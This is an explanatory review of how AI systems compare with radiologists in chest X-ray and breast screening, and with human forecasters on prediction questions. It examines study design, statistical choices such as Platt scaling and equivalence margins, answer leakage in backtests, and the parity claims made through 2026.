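The same team soon published a more careful test, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018), which compared a successor called CheXNeXt with nine radiologists, three of them still in training. Three chest specialists outside that group set the correct answers by majority vote. For pneumonia, the ROC area was 0.851 for CheXNeXt and 0.823 for the radiologists. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.087 to 0.125, so the lead was no longer statistically significant.

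CheXNeXt did significantly better than the radiologists on one of 14 conditions (atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung) and significantly worse on three (an enlarged heart, emphysema and hiatal hernia). Its worst result was on emphysema, where it scored 0.704 against the radiologists' 0.911. Fourteen independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have about a 51% chance of producing at least one false positive. Rajpurkar and colleagues used stricter 99.6% intervals to reduce this risk.

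The CheXNeXt paper reported "radiologist-level performance on 11 pathologies", but that number counts every non-significant difference as a match. With PI-CAI's margin of 0.05, the same intervals would show that CheXNeXt was no worse than the radiologists on only six of the 14 conditions, and pneumonia would not be one of them. Ordinary 95% intervals are narrower and might add one or two more. Still, CheXNeXt came close to practising radiologists on many conditions, and it read the 420 images in 1.5 minutes, while the radiologists took 240 minutes on average.

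### Google's breast screening system

In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their AI system had beaten radiologists at reading screening mammograms in both the United States and Britain. They compared it with the decisions radiologists had recorded when the women were screened. They also tested a version trained only on British images to see whether it would work in another country.

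| Comparison | Gain in sensitivity | Gain in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| US radiologists | 9.4 points | 5.7 points |
| US radiologists, with a system trained only on British images | 8.1 points | 3.5 points |
| British first readers | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |

The system's lead was over three times as large in the United States as in Britain. One likely reason is that British readers are more skilled, since their screening programme sets a high minimum workload. The two countries also screen women at different intervals, and the researchers waited different lengths of time in each for missed cancers to appear, so reader skill may not explain the whole gap.

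The US baseline was unusually weak. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) report in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* that the US radiologists found 48.1% of the cancers and correctly cleared 80.8% of the other women. Both figures are lower than in normal US or European practice. Freeman and colleagues could not tell whether the radiologists were less skilled or the cases were harder. The long follow-up probably lowered the detection rate, because any cancer the radiologists had not flagged counted as missed if a biopsy confirmed it within 27 months, and some of these cancers may not have been visible on the scan.

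McKinney and colleagues also ran a reader study in which six radiologists read 500 of the US mammograms. The system beat all six, and its area under the ROC curve was 0.115 higher than their average. This supports the claim that it outperformed individual radiologists on a fixed set of images, but six people are too few to represent the profession, and none of them could consult a second reader.

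In October 2020 Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues argued in *Nature* that McKinney's team had published too little about its methods, and none of its code, for others to check the work. The team had said that the code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools to release. In response to the criticism, it published more details of how it had trained the system. The critics had not shown that the result was wrong, but without the code, outsiders could not repeat the training or see how much the result depended on the team's choices.

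### Why large studies reversed the small ones

Freeman and colleagues wrote their review for the UK National Screening Committee, which wanted to know whether breast screening programmes should use AI. The 12 studies that met their standards covered 131,822 women, and the results depended on the kind of study.

| | Small laboratory studies | Large studies of screening records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 5 | 3 |
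| Women | 1,086 | 79,910 |
| Women with cancer | 520 (48%) | 1,878 (2.4%) |
| Human baseline | Radiologists who read the images for the study | Decisions that radiologists had made during screening |
| Result | AI ahead of a single radiologist in all five | 34 of 36 AI systems behind a single radiologist |

Only two of the five laboratory studies compared an AI system directly with radiologists. The other three found that radiologists did better with an AI system's help than without it.

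Of the 36 systems, 31 were entries in a single competition, the DREAM challenge, so most of the 34 that did worse than radiologists were tested on scans from the same 68,008 Swedish women. The two exceptions were Google's system and one of three commercial products in another Swedish study.

Freeman and colleagues also write in their summary that every system was less accurate than two or more radiologists in consensus. But only the two Swedish studies made that comparison, so the finding applies only to the systems tested in them. Google's US data included just one radiologist's decision for each woman.

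### Enriched samples

Screening finds cancer in 0.6% to 0.8% of women, so a random sample of 200 mammograms would probably contain one or two cancers. Researchers who want to test radiologists on a few hundred images therefore add cancer cases to "enrich" the sample. In the five laboratory studies, 40% to 74% of the women had cancer.

Enrichment can change whether an AI system or a radiologist scores higher. Suppose the AI system has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the radiologist has 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

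| | AI system | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory sample (100 women with cancer, 100 without): correct calls | 175 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Screening (80 women with cancer, 9,920 without): correct calls | 8,996 of 10,000 | 9,484 of 10,000 |
| Screening: cancers found | 68 | 60 |
| Screening: false alarms | 992 | 496 |

The AI system makes more correct calls than the radiologists in the laboratory but far fewer in screening, although the sensitivity and specificity of each are the same in both settings. In screening, it finds eight more cancers but raises 496 more false alarms, or 62 for each extra cancer. Some people might accept that trade-off, but it is not apparent from the laboratory sample, where the AI system finds ten more cancers and raises only five more false alarms.

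Enrichment can also change which cancers the readers see. In two of the laboratory studies, a radiologist first removed images with obvious signs of cancer. In a third, every cancer was one that radiologists had originally missed. Selecting missed cancers was bound to make radiologists look weak, and it gave the software a good chance to look helpful.

Some of the large studies used enriched samples. In DREAM, which sampled consecutive women, 1.1% had cancer, compared with 8.4% in the other Swedish study and 22.2% in Google's. The researchers in the two enriched studies used statistical weights to approximate a normal screening population.

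### Readers outside their usual work

Radiologists behave differently in a laboratory study. They know that no patient will be harmed by a mistake, and they may guess that the sample contains many cancers. This seems to increase their false alarms. In ordinary US screening, radiologists raise a false alarm for about 11% of healthy women. In the four laboratory studies that tested US radiologists, the rate without AI was between 22% and 33%.

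In one of these studies, DeepHealth's AI system had the same sensitivity as five radiologists and a specificity 24 points higher, 90.9% against 66.9%. But its specificity was only about two points higher than that of ordinary US practice. This second comparison is rough, since the laboratory cases were probably harder than average. If so, the two-point difference understates the AI system's advantage.

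The large studies avoided the problem by using decisions from real screening, but this probably biased the results against AI, because the radiologists' decisions determined who had a biopsy. If only the AI system flagged a woman with a slow-growing cancer, and the cancer went undiagnosed during follow-up (12 months in the DREAM data), the correct call counted as a false alarm.

This bias is too small to explain the DREAM result. When the best entry's sensitivity matched the first radiologist's, its specificity was 88%, compared with the radiologist's 96.7%, which amounts to about 5,900 extra false alarms. The whole sample contained only about 750 known cancers, so hidden cancers could account for some of those false alarms, but not most.

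### One reader or two

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a third. The second reader can catch a cancer that the first one missed, and the readers can dismiss a false alarm when they discuss the case. Double reading can therefore improve both sensitivity and specificity, which a single reader can't do just by becoming more or less cautious.

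The DREAM data show how much this raises the standard for AI. The organisers set the cut-off so that the best entry found the same share of cancers as the radiologists, then compared the entry's specificity with theirs.

| Human baseline | Cancers found by both sides | AI system's specificity | Radiologists' specificity | False alarms per 1,000 healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 77.1% | 88.0% | 96.7% | AI 120, radiologist 33 |
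| Two readers in consensus | 83.9% | 81.2% | 98.5% | AI 188, radiologists 15 |

The AI system raised almost four times as many false alarms as one radiologist and over 12 times as many as two. Combining the eight best entries raised specificity to 92.5%, which was still below the first reader's.

The commercial product that beat a single radiologist found fewer cancers than two radiologists in consensus. With its cut-off set to match the first reader's specificity, it found 81.9% of cancers, compared with 77.4% for the first reader, 80.1% for the second and 85.0% for the consensus. Its differences from the second reader and the consensus were both small enough to be due to chance. The other two products in the same study found only about 67%. The study did not name the manufacturers, so a hospital could not have used it to choose the best product.

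AI looked more useful when combined with radiologists' decisions. When the DREAM organisers combined the eight best entries with the first radiologist's decision, specificity rose from 96.7% to 98.5% at the same sensitivity. Combining the entries with the consensus of two radiologists did not significantly improve performance. Freeman and colleagues excluded simulated combinations like these from their main results because the simulations rest on assumptions about how radiologists would respond to the software.

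### What wider audits found

Breast screening was not unusual. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with doctors on medical images, including eye scans and photographs of skin. Only nine were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the test before collecting the cases, and only six tested the AI system in a working clinic. The median number of experts per study was four, too few to estimate precisely how the average expert performs.

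The abstracts mostly did not reflect these limits. Sixty-one of the 81 said AI was at least comparable to doctors, and 23 of those called it superior. None of the 23 mentioned a need for further prospective trials. Only two of the 81 said AI was not superior. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Outsiders could not get the full data for 95% of the studies or the full code for 93%.

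Nagendran and colleagues also found two completed randomised trials, which had opposite results. In one, an AI system for diagnosing cataracts in children was 87% accurate, compared with 99% for senior consultants. The system had been 98% accurate in an earlier, non-randomised test. In the other trial, software that pointed out possible growths during a colonoscopy helped doctors find adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients, compared with 20% without it.

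*Radiology artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Judge and colleagues, 2022), a review known as RAISE, covered 535 studies of AI in radiology from 2015 to 2019. Ninety-eight percent were retrospective, meaning they used images from past patients. About a third compared the AI system with radiologists. Many of the others compared it with older software, often on tasks such as outlining an organ, so RAISE describes the quality of research in the field more than how AI performed against radiologists.

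In 66% of the RAISE studies, the reference standard was the radiologist's original report, so finding a tumour the radiologist had missed would count as an error by the AI system. Only 9% used pathology, such as a biopsy.

In RAISE, Kelly and colleagues could also compare systems' results on data like their training data with their results on data from elsewhere in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average on the data from elsewhere, and by 44% in the worst case. A 6% drop could erase many of the leads that AI systems have had over radiologists. Some systems may not have had a fair test even on data like their training data. In *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, O’Shea, Sharkey and colleagues (2021) checked 186 studies of AI that diagnoses cancer from scans, and only 49% had clearly tested the system on images not used to develop it.

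Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis*, concluded from nine studies, including the CheXNeXt one, that AI performed about as well as doctors and better than less experienced ones. This fairly summarizes what the nine studies reported. Freeman and colleagues reached a different conclusion partly because they excluded studies that had tested a system only on data from the place where it was developed.

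### Breast screening since 2021

AI systems have improved since the DREAM challenge. Lunit's program beat the average specialist in the British reader study by Taib and colleagues and in the smaller Korean one by Lee and colleagues. Two studies from 2026 show how much the result still depends on the study's design.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested a commercial program, Breast-SlimView, on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists with 1 to 25 years of experience read the same images.

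| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% |
| Five radiologists, average | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Most sensitive radiologist | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| Most specific radiologist | 81.5% | 96.8% |

Sossavi and colleagues set the program's cut-off to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, so the near-tie on sensitivity follows from that choice. The informative result is the difference in specificity. Among 1,000 readings without cancer, the program would raise about 285 false alarms and the average radiologist 155.

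The abstract gives the program's specificity as 79.5%, but the results section shows that this was the figure after a second radiologist had checked the program's work. A reader who saw only the abstract would think the program was 5 points behind the radiologists instead of 13.

Sossavi and colleagues then had four other radiologists act as second readers. The final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time when the program had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had. The second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a mistake by the program as one by a radiologist, but the program made so many more mistakes that the final decisions were still less accurate.

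The other 2026 study is much more favourable to AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,356 women through the German screening programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result, and the system, Transpara, read it independently. A panel then discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. The women were ordinary screening participants and the radiologists were doing their normal jobs, so the study avoided both enrichment and the laboratory effect.

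| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found, out of 115 | Cases flagged for discussion |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, average | 88 (76.5%) | 887 |
| AI alone | 102 (88.7%) | 1,223 |
| Two radiologists | 105 (91.3%) | 1,403 |
| One radiologist and AI | 111 (96.5%) | 1,848 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 (100%) | 2,264 |

Transpara found 14 more cancers than the average radiologist, but it also raised 322 more false alarms for the panel to discuss. That is 23 per extra cancer, far fewer than in the invented example above. Transpara alone found slightly fewer cancers than two radiologists did. One radiologist working with Transpara found six more cancers than two radiologists did, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

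The percentages are all too high because the 115 cancers include only those that at least one of the three readers flagged. Nobody knows how many cancers all three missed. Leaving those out should not affect the ranking much, but it is why the bottom row shows a perfect score.

A count of cancers also gives each one equal weight. The nine invasive cancers that only Transpara found were all of a type that tends to grow slowly. Four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Giving more weight to dangerous cancers would narrow the program's lead over the average radiologist, though the numbers are too small to say by how much.

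Other studies, such as the MASAI trial in Sweden and the PRAIM study in Germany, test AI working with radiologists rather than against them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* covered 10,889 women in Aberdeen, where routine screening found 106 cancers and AI support led to 11 more. The system could not read another 1,260 mammograms because they fell outside the types it accepts. A human reader has to handle those, so a comparison based only on images the AI accepts leaves out this work.

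### General-purpose models

Each of these systems does one job, but general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can also interpret scans. In September 2025 Suvrankar Datta and colleagues published *Radiology's Last Exam*, which compared such models with radiologists on 50 hard cases from several types of scan. Fully qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%.

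Gemini beat the trainees by three cases out of 50, too few to establish that it was better. The radiologists beat Gemini by 16 cases, a gap much harder to attribute to chance. But the choice of cases probably favoured the radiologists, because the test rewards recognising rare conditions at a glance, which takes years of practice. The gap might have been smaller on common findings in ordinary scans.

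These scores are also more than a year old. Within two months of GPT-5's result, Gemini 3 Pro scored 21 points higher, and Google and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to how today's models compare with radiologists.

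## How did the 2024 claims of superhuman forecasting hold up?

In 2024 three research teams published widely discussed tests of whether language models can predict events as well as people do. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searches the news before it answers. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) pooled the answers of twelve models. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, made the strongest claim. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, they announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine that they described as superhuman.

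All three teams compared their systems with the combined forecast of a crowd, the people who had answered the same question on a platform such as Metaculus. Crowds are hard to beat, and Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which all the forecasters together did better than the best 5, 10 or 30.

| | Questions | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Choice that shaped the claim |
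|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | 177 | 0.0999, or 0.0934 after recalibration | 0.0952 | Recalibrating only the system's forecasts |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 31 | 0.20 | 0.19 | Treating a difference of up to 0.081 as equality |
| Halawi and colleagues | 914 | 0.179 | 0.149 | Stressing how near the system came, and where it won |

### Recalibrating one side

FiveThirtyNine, a bot that ran on GPT-4o, searched for news articles, weighed the reasons for and against an event, and gave a probability. Phan and colleagues tested it on Metaculus questions that had already resolved, and tried to limit it to articles available at the time. Their announcement gave the bot's accuracy as 87.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points, and the crowd's as 87.0%, a difference of about one question. Accuracy is also a crude measure because it usually counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct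 side of 50%, so 51% and 99% count the same.

The Brier score distinguishes a 51% forecast from a 99% forecast, and the crowd had the better score, 0.0952 to the bot's 0.0999, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus. The bot took the lead only after Phan and colleagues applied Platt scaling to its forecasts.

Platt scaling turns a probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), multiplies the result by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the total back into a probability. The analyst picks the a and b that best fit a set of questions with known outcomes. If b is 0 and a is greater than 1, every forecast except 50% moves towards 0% or 100%. With a = 1.5, the effect is:

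| Original forecast | 50% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After scaling | 50% | 65% | 89% | 99% |

Scaling forecasts away from 50% suits language models because they tend to hedge. Halawi and colleagues noticed that their system rarely gave very low probabilities, and they suspected its safety training was the cause. Hedging worsens a forecaster's score even when the underlying judgment is good. If a forecaster gives probability p to events that happen with frequency q, the Brier score averages q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Suppose the events that a bot rates at 80% happen eight times out of nine. Restating those forecasts as 89% improves its score on them from 0.107 to 0.099. Scaling shrinks the second term, the penalty for stating the wrong probability, but it does not help a forecaster tell likely events from unlikely ones.

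Scaling improved FiveThirtyNine's score by 0.0065, which turned a deficit of 0.0047 into a lead of 0.0018. The crowd's forecasts were not scaled, and FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if they had been. A gain of 0.0018, less than a third of the bot's, would have tied the crowd with the bot. FutureSearch sells forecasting tools and disclosed that simple bots with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete. It later withdrew one mistaken criticism of how Phan and colleagues had measured the crowd, but its question about scaling is still fair.

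Scaling might have improved the crowd's score by less than 0.0018, because Halawi and colleagues found that crowd forecasts were already well calibrated on their questions, meaning that events rated at 80% happened about 80% of the time. A developer can also reasonably treat scaling as part of the system, provided that a and b come from questions outside the test. Metaculus found that scaling improved other bots' scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But the lead it gave FiveThirtyNine was tiny, totaling 0.32 points over 177 questions. A single event could account for that lead if the crowd gave it an 80% chance, the bot gave it 57%, and it didn't happen.

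Phan and colleagues defended the word "superhuman" by arguing that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches the crowd must be too. They compared this with calling an image classifier superhuman at one benchmark despite its known weaknesses. By this definition, a bot only has to tie with the crowd, which most readers would not expect from the headline.

### A margin wider than the gap to guessing

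Schoenegger and colleagues took 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, and asked each of the twelve models for three forecasts within 48 hours of a question opening. They used the median of all the models' answers as the machine crowd's forecast, and the Metaculus median at about the same time as the human crowd's. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, so they could not have leaked.

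They pre-registered their main analyses and labelled the others as exploratory.

| Analysis | Pre-registered? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine crowd against always saying 50% | Yes | Machine crowd significantly better, 0.20 against 0.25 |
| Machine crowd against human crowd | Yes | No significant difference, 0.20 against 0.19 |
| Models and human crowd against one another | Yes | One model, Coral, significantly worse than several others |
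| Whether the two crowds are equally accurate | No | Equal within a margin of 0.081 |

A non-significant difference on 31 questions is weak evidence of equality. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.09, so the machine crowd could have been far better than the human crowd or no better than chance. Schoenegger and colleagues also used a test for two unrelated samples, although both crowds had answered the same questions. A test that compared them question by question would probably have been more precise.

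Schoenegger and colleagues chose their margin for equality after seeing the data. They set it at half a standard deviation, or 0.081, because by convention that counts as a medium-sized effect. A margin defined this way grows as the scores become more scattered, whether or not a difference of that size matters to anyone who uses the forecasts.

FutureSearch showed that, under this margin, the human crowd, which scored 0.19, would count as equal to someone who says 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. The gap of 0.06 is inside the margin. Superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts, would also count as equal to ordinary participants in the tournaments that made them known, though they scored 0.146 and the ordinary participants scored 0.195.

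The statistical test also requires the uncertainty around the gap to fit inside the margin. The 50% forecaster would probably have failed the test with 31 questions, but would have passed with the same scores on about 220. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds were "quite wide", but described them in the abstract as "medium-effect-size", which a reader can't convert into Brier points.

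*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that pooled models fell well short of a prediction market, where people bet repeatedly and react to one another and to the news. It attributes the difference from Schoenegger and colleagues' result to their weaker baseline, a panel of people who answered at about the same time.

### "In some settings"

Halawi and colleagues built the most elaborate of the three systems. It wrote search queries, summarised the most relevant news articles, and averaged six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4, one fine-tuned on examples of successful forecasting. They tested it at up to five dates between each question's opening and closing.

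"Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models" claims in its abstract that its system "nears" the crowd's combined forecast and "in some settings surpasses it". The system closed 70% of the gap between the Brier score from always answering 50% and the crowd's score, so "nears" is defensible. But the remaining gap was 0.03, and the paper elsewhere calls an advantage of more than 0.02 over guessing "a large margin". FutureSearch considered this by far the best of the four papers it reviewed and objected mainly to the wording.

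| Forecasts included | System | Crowd | Share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 100% |
| At least five relevant articles found | 0.175 | 0.142 | 84% |
| First three dates only | 0.186 | 0.162 | 66% or 84% (the paper gives both) |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 51% |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 | 22% |

The system beat the crowd only in the last two rows. Its lead of 0.002 is smaller than the standard error of either score. Halawi and colleagues call the lead of 0.007 significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but the usual threshold is about two. They warn that their standard errors are probably too small, because forecasts on the same question at different dates are not independent.

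The system won in the rows where forecasting was hardest, and its score of 0.240 is barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Choosing questions on which the crowd was unsure excludes those it had nearly settled, where the crowd scored best. The system also can't replace the crowd if it needs the crowd's forecast to select the questions.

Halawi and colleagues properly chose these conditions on a separate set of older questions before turning to the test set. When the crowd was unsure, the system led by 0.047 on the older questions (0.199 against 0.246), but by only 0.002 on the newer test questions. Combining the system's forecasts with the crowd's, with four times as much weight on the crowd, improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146, which may be the more useful result.

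### How answers leak into a test about the past

Waiting for events to happen takes months, so researchers often use backtesting, in which they ask a system about past events and try to hide everything published after a chosen date. Leakage occurs when information about the answer gets through anyway. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen.

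| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical leakage | The test includes only questions that already have answers, which can give the answer away | By 2025, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" could have been settled only as a "no", since she would have turned 100 in 2026 |
| Unreliable date limits in searches | Pages change after their publication date, and search engines rank old pages by what later proved important | A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gives prominence to the city's virology institute |
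| Trust in a model's cutoff date | A model may know about events after the date when its training data supposedly ended | GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a US–China summit in mid-November, though it may have guessed |

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer. If the system had scored perfectly on that share of the test, its score on the rest would have been about 0.186 instead of 0.179, which would slightly widen its deficit without changing the conclusion. FiveThirtyNine's lead was far more sensitive to leaked answers. If it would normally score 0.1 on a question, four leaked answers out of 177 would be enough to produce the whole lead.

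A system can also score well by copying people. Backtests often use questions from public platforms, so the crowd's forecast may be in the training data or the search results. When Schoenegger and colleagues showed Claude 2 and GPT-4 the human median, Claude 2's Brier score improved from 0.22 to 0.15 and GPT-4's from 0.17 to 0.14. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did better still. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving systems the crowd's forecast openly and measuring how much they improve on it.

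They argue that a backtest can't rule out leakage as the cause of a result, which matters most when the claimed lead is small. They don't claim to have shown that leakage produced any of the published results.

### An attempt to repeat the result

In September 2024 Danny Halawi, the first author of the rival system, ran FiveThirtyNine's published code on 324 new questions opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, as quoted in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The new questions were harder for the crowd as well, but the bot trailed the crowd by more than ten times as much as it had before scaling in the original test.

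Halawi also pointed out that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023. Phan and colleagues had treated October 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, and Metaculus had a question about the speakership.

Another critic tested the date limit on searches by searching Google for "Israel attack on Iran", one of the announcement's example topics, and excluding anything dated after 1 October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. He later found that the bot's code checked for tags showing when an article had last changed, though he doubted that this would catch every leak. One of the bot's developers replied publicly that the team had screened for leaks more strictly than its critics assumed. The short technical report had not described that screening.

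The rerun is not conclusive. Halawi posted it informally, he had a competing system, and one participant in the discussion wanted someone else to check the method before trusting it. Still, other evidence pointed the same way. A user asked FiveThirtyNine whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 and got 35%, then asked about 2040 and got 30%. Anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040, so the second probability should have been at least as high as the first. Phan and colleagues had acknowledged that the bot's probabilities were not always consistent.

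A Metaculus representative offered to pay the bot's running costs if the team entered it in a tournament on unresolved questions. Metaculus also had an interest in the result, since its own crowd was the baseline, but a live test would have removed the dispute over leakage.

### The AIA Forecaster

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts.

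Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater chose the harder comparison. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, in which several AI agents research a question separately. A supervising agent then runs more searches to settle any disagreements, and Platt scaling corrects the final forecast. The researchers tested the system on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, and on a new set from busy prediction markets.

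| Test | AIA Forecaster | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 498 questions | 0.1076 | 0.1110 (superforecasters' median) |
| ForecastBench, updated set of 602 questions | 0.1099 | 0.1152 (superforecasters' median) |
| ForecastBench, 76 questions from prediction markets | 0.0753 | 0.0740 (superforecasters' median) |
| New set, 322 market questions at five dates each | 0.1258 | 0.1106 (market price) |

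Alur and colleagues described the system as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although it scored slightly better than they did on the main test. That claim is more modest than "superhuman" and rests on 498 questions instead of 31. Alur and colleagues also called ForecastBench "relatively easy" and reported that the system trailed the market on the harder set. Forecasts that combined the system's with the market price were more accurate than the price alone.

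Some of the choices that shaped the 2024 claims remain. Only the AI system's forecasts went through Platt scaling. On the 76 market questions, the system could see the market price, and without it the score worsened from 0.075 to 0.085, clearly behind the superforecasters. Human forecasters can often look up prices too, so the better score isn't unfair, but it partly reflects the judgment of the people who set those prices.

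Alur and colleagues checked for leakage more thoroughly than the 2024 teams had. They had a language model flag search results that revealed later events, then reviewed 502 records by hand. The model had caught 16 of the 25 leaks they found. They estimated that 1.65% of all search results contained a leak, recalculated the scores under pessimistic assumptions, and concluded that leakage did not explain the result. Even at that rate, if each forecast drew on 20 results and leaks were independent, 28% of forecasts would include at least one leak, though many leaks would reveal little.

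The strongest check was a live test on 64 open markets in August 2025, where the system scored 0.1002. Alur and colleagues say 64 markets are too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's, and no superforecasters took part. *AI Forecasting in 2026* considers this the most careful of the parity claims but doesn't accept it as proof. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. According to *The Copier Line*, the forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the human scores were two years old.

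## Do AI systems now forecast as well as the best people?

By late 2026, the strongest AI forecasting systems were so close to the best human forecasters that neither of the two main live tests showed a clear difference between them. Both tests use questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a system's training data, a concern critics raised about the 2024 studies. ForecastBench compares current AI systems with forecasts that people made in July 2024, while the Metaculus tournaments give people and bots the same questions at nearly the same time.

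### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the ForecastBench benchmark. The paper *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) described the first version. Every two weeks the institute releases a new set of yes-or-no questions, currently 500 per set, and scores the forecasts as the answers become known.

| | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
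| Source | Software fills in templates from databases of conflicts, share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia | Prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus |
| Example | Will there be more riots than usual in the Philippines before a given date? | Will a person set foot on Mars by 2030? |
| Help in the question | The current value of the statistic | The market price ten days before forecasts are due |
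| Forecasts per question | Up to eight, for dates from a week to ten years ahead | One |
| Share of the overall score | Half | Half |

A market price works as a probability. When a contract that pays $1 if an event happens sells for 36 cents, the price implies that the event is about 36% likely. Where a platform has no betting, ForecastBench uses the crowd's combined forecast instead.

The only human forecasts come from July 2024. Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters nine days to answer 20 questions each from a set of 200. Each question received eight forecasts on average, and they scored the median. They also surveyed 500 members of the public. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

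| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the price | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown the price | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters forecast clearly better than the best model. Seeing the price improved Claude's forecasts on market questions considerably, but they were still worse than the public's.

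The overall score is the average of the other two columns, so 76 market forecasts count as much as 422 dataset forecasts. If every forecast counted equally, the superforecasters' score would be 0.111 instead of 0.096. The AIA Forecaster's main comparison uses 0.111 as the human score, so the same people can appear to have quite different levels of skill depending on the weighting. Karger and colleagues also scored forecasts on market questions that were still open against the platform's latest crowd forecast, which rewards agreement with the crowd.

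### Different questions for people and machines

Today's AI systems have answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024. A raw Brier score would favour whichever side had the easier questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the adjustment method differs between the two types of question.

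On a market question, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price is 80% and the event happens, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has a Brier score of 0.01 and an adjusted score of 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market price.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. AI models that answered both old and new questions make it possible to compare forecasters who answered only one set. For example, if the superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 on the 2024 questions and model B beat model A by 0.04 on newer ones, the method would put model B ahead of the superforecasters by 0.01, although the two never answered the same question.

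Each link adds uncertainty. If both differences in the example have a standard error of 0.01, the estimated lead has a standard error of 0.014 and a 95% interval from −0.018 to 0.038. The method also assumes that model A is equally good in both periods. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so the institute stops using a model for these estimates a year after its training data end.

### The parity claim of July 2026

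In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues projected parity in November 2026 by extending the trend in a straight line. A later projection gave March 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* then moved the date to May 2027 just by measuring the same progress on a new scale. The date changed because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

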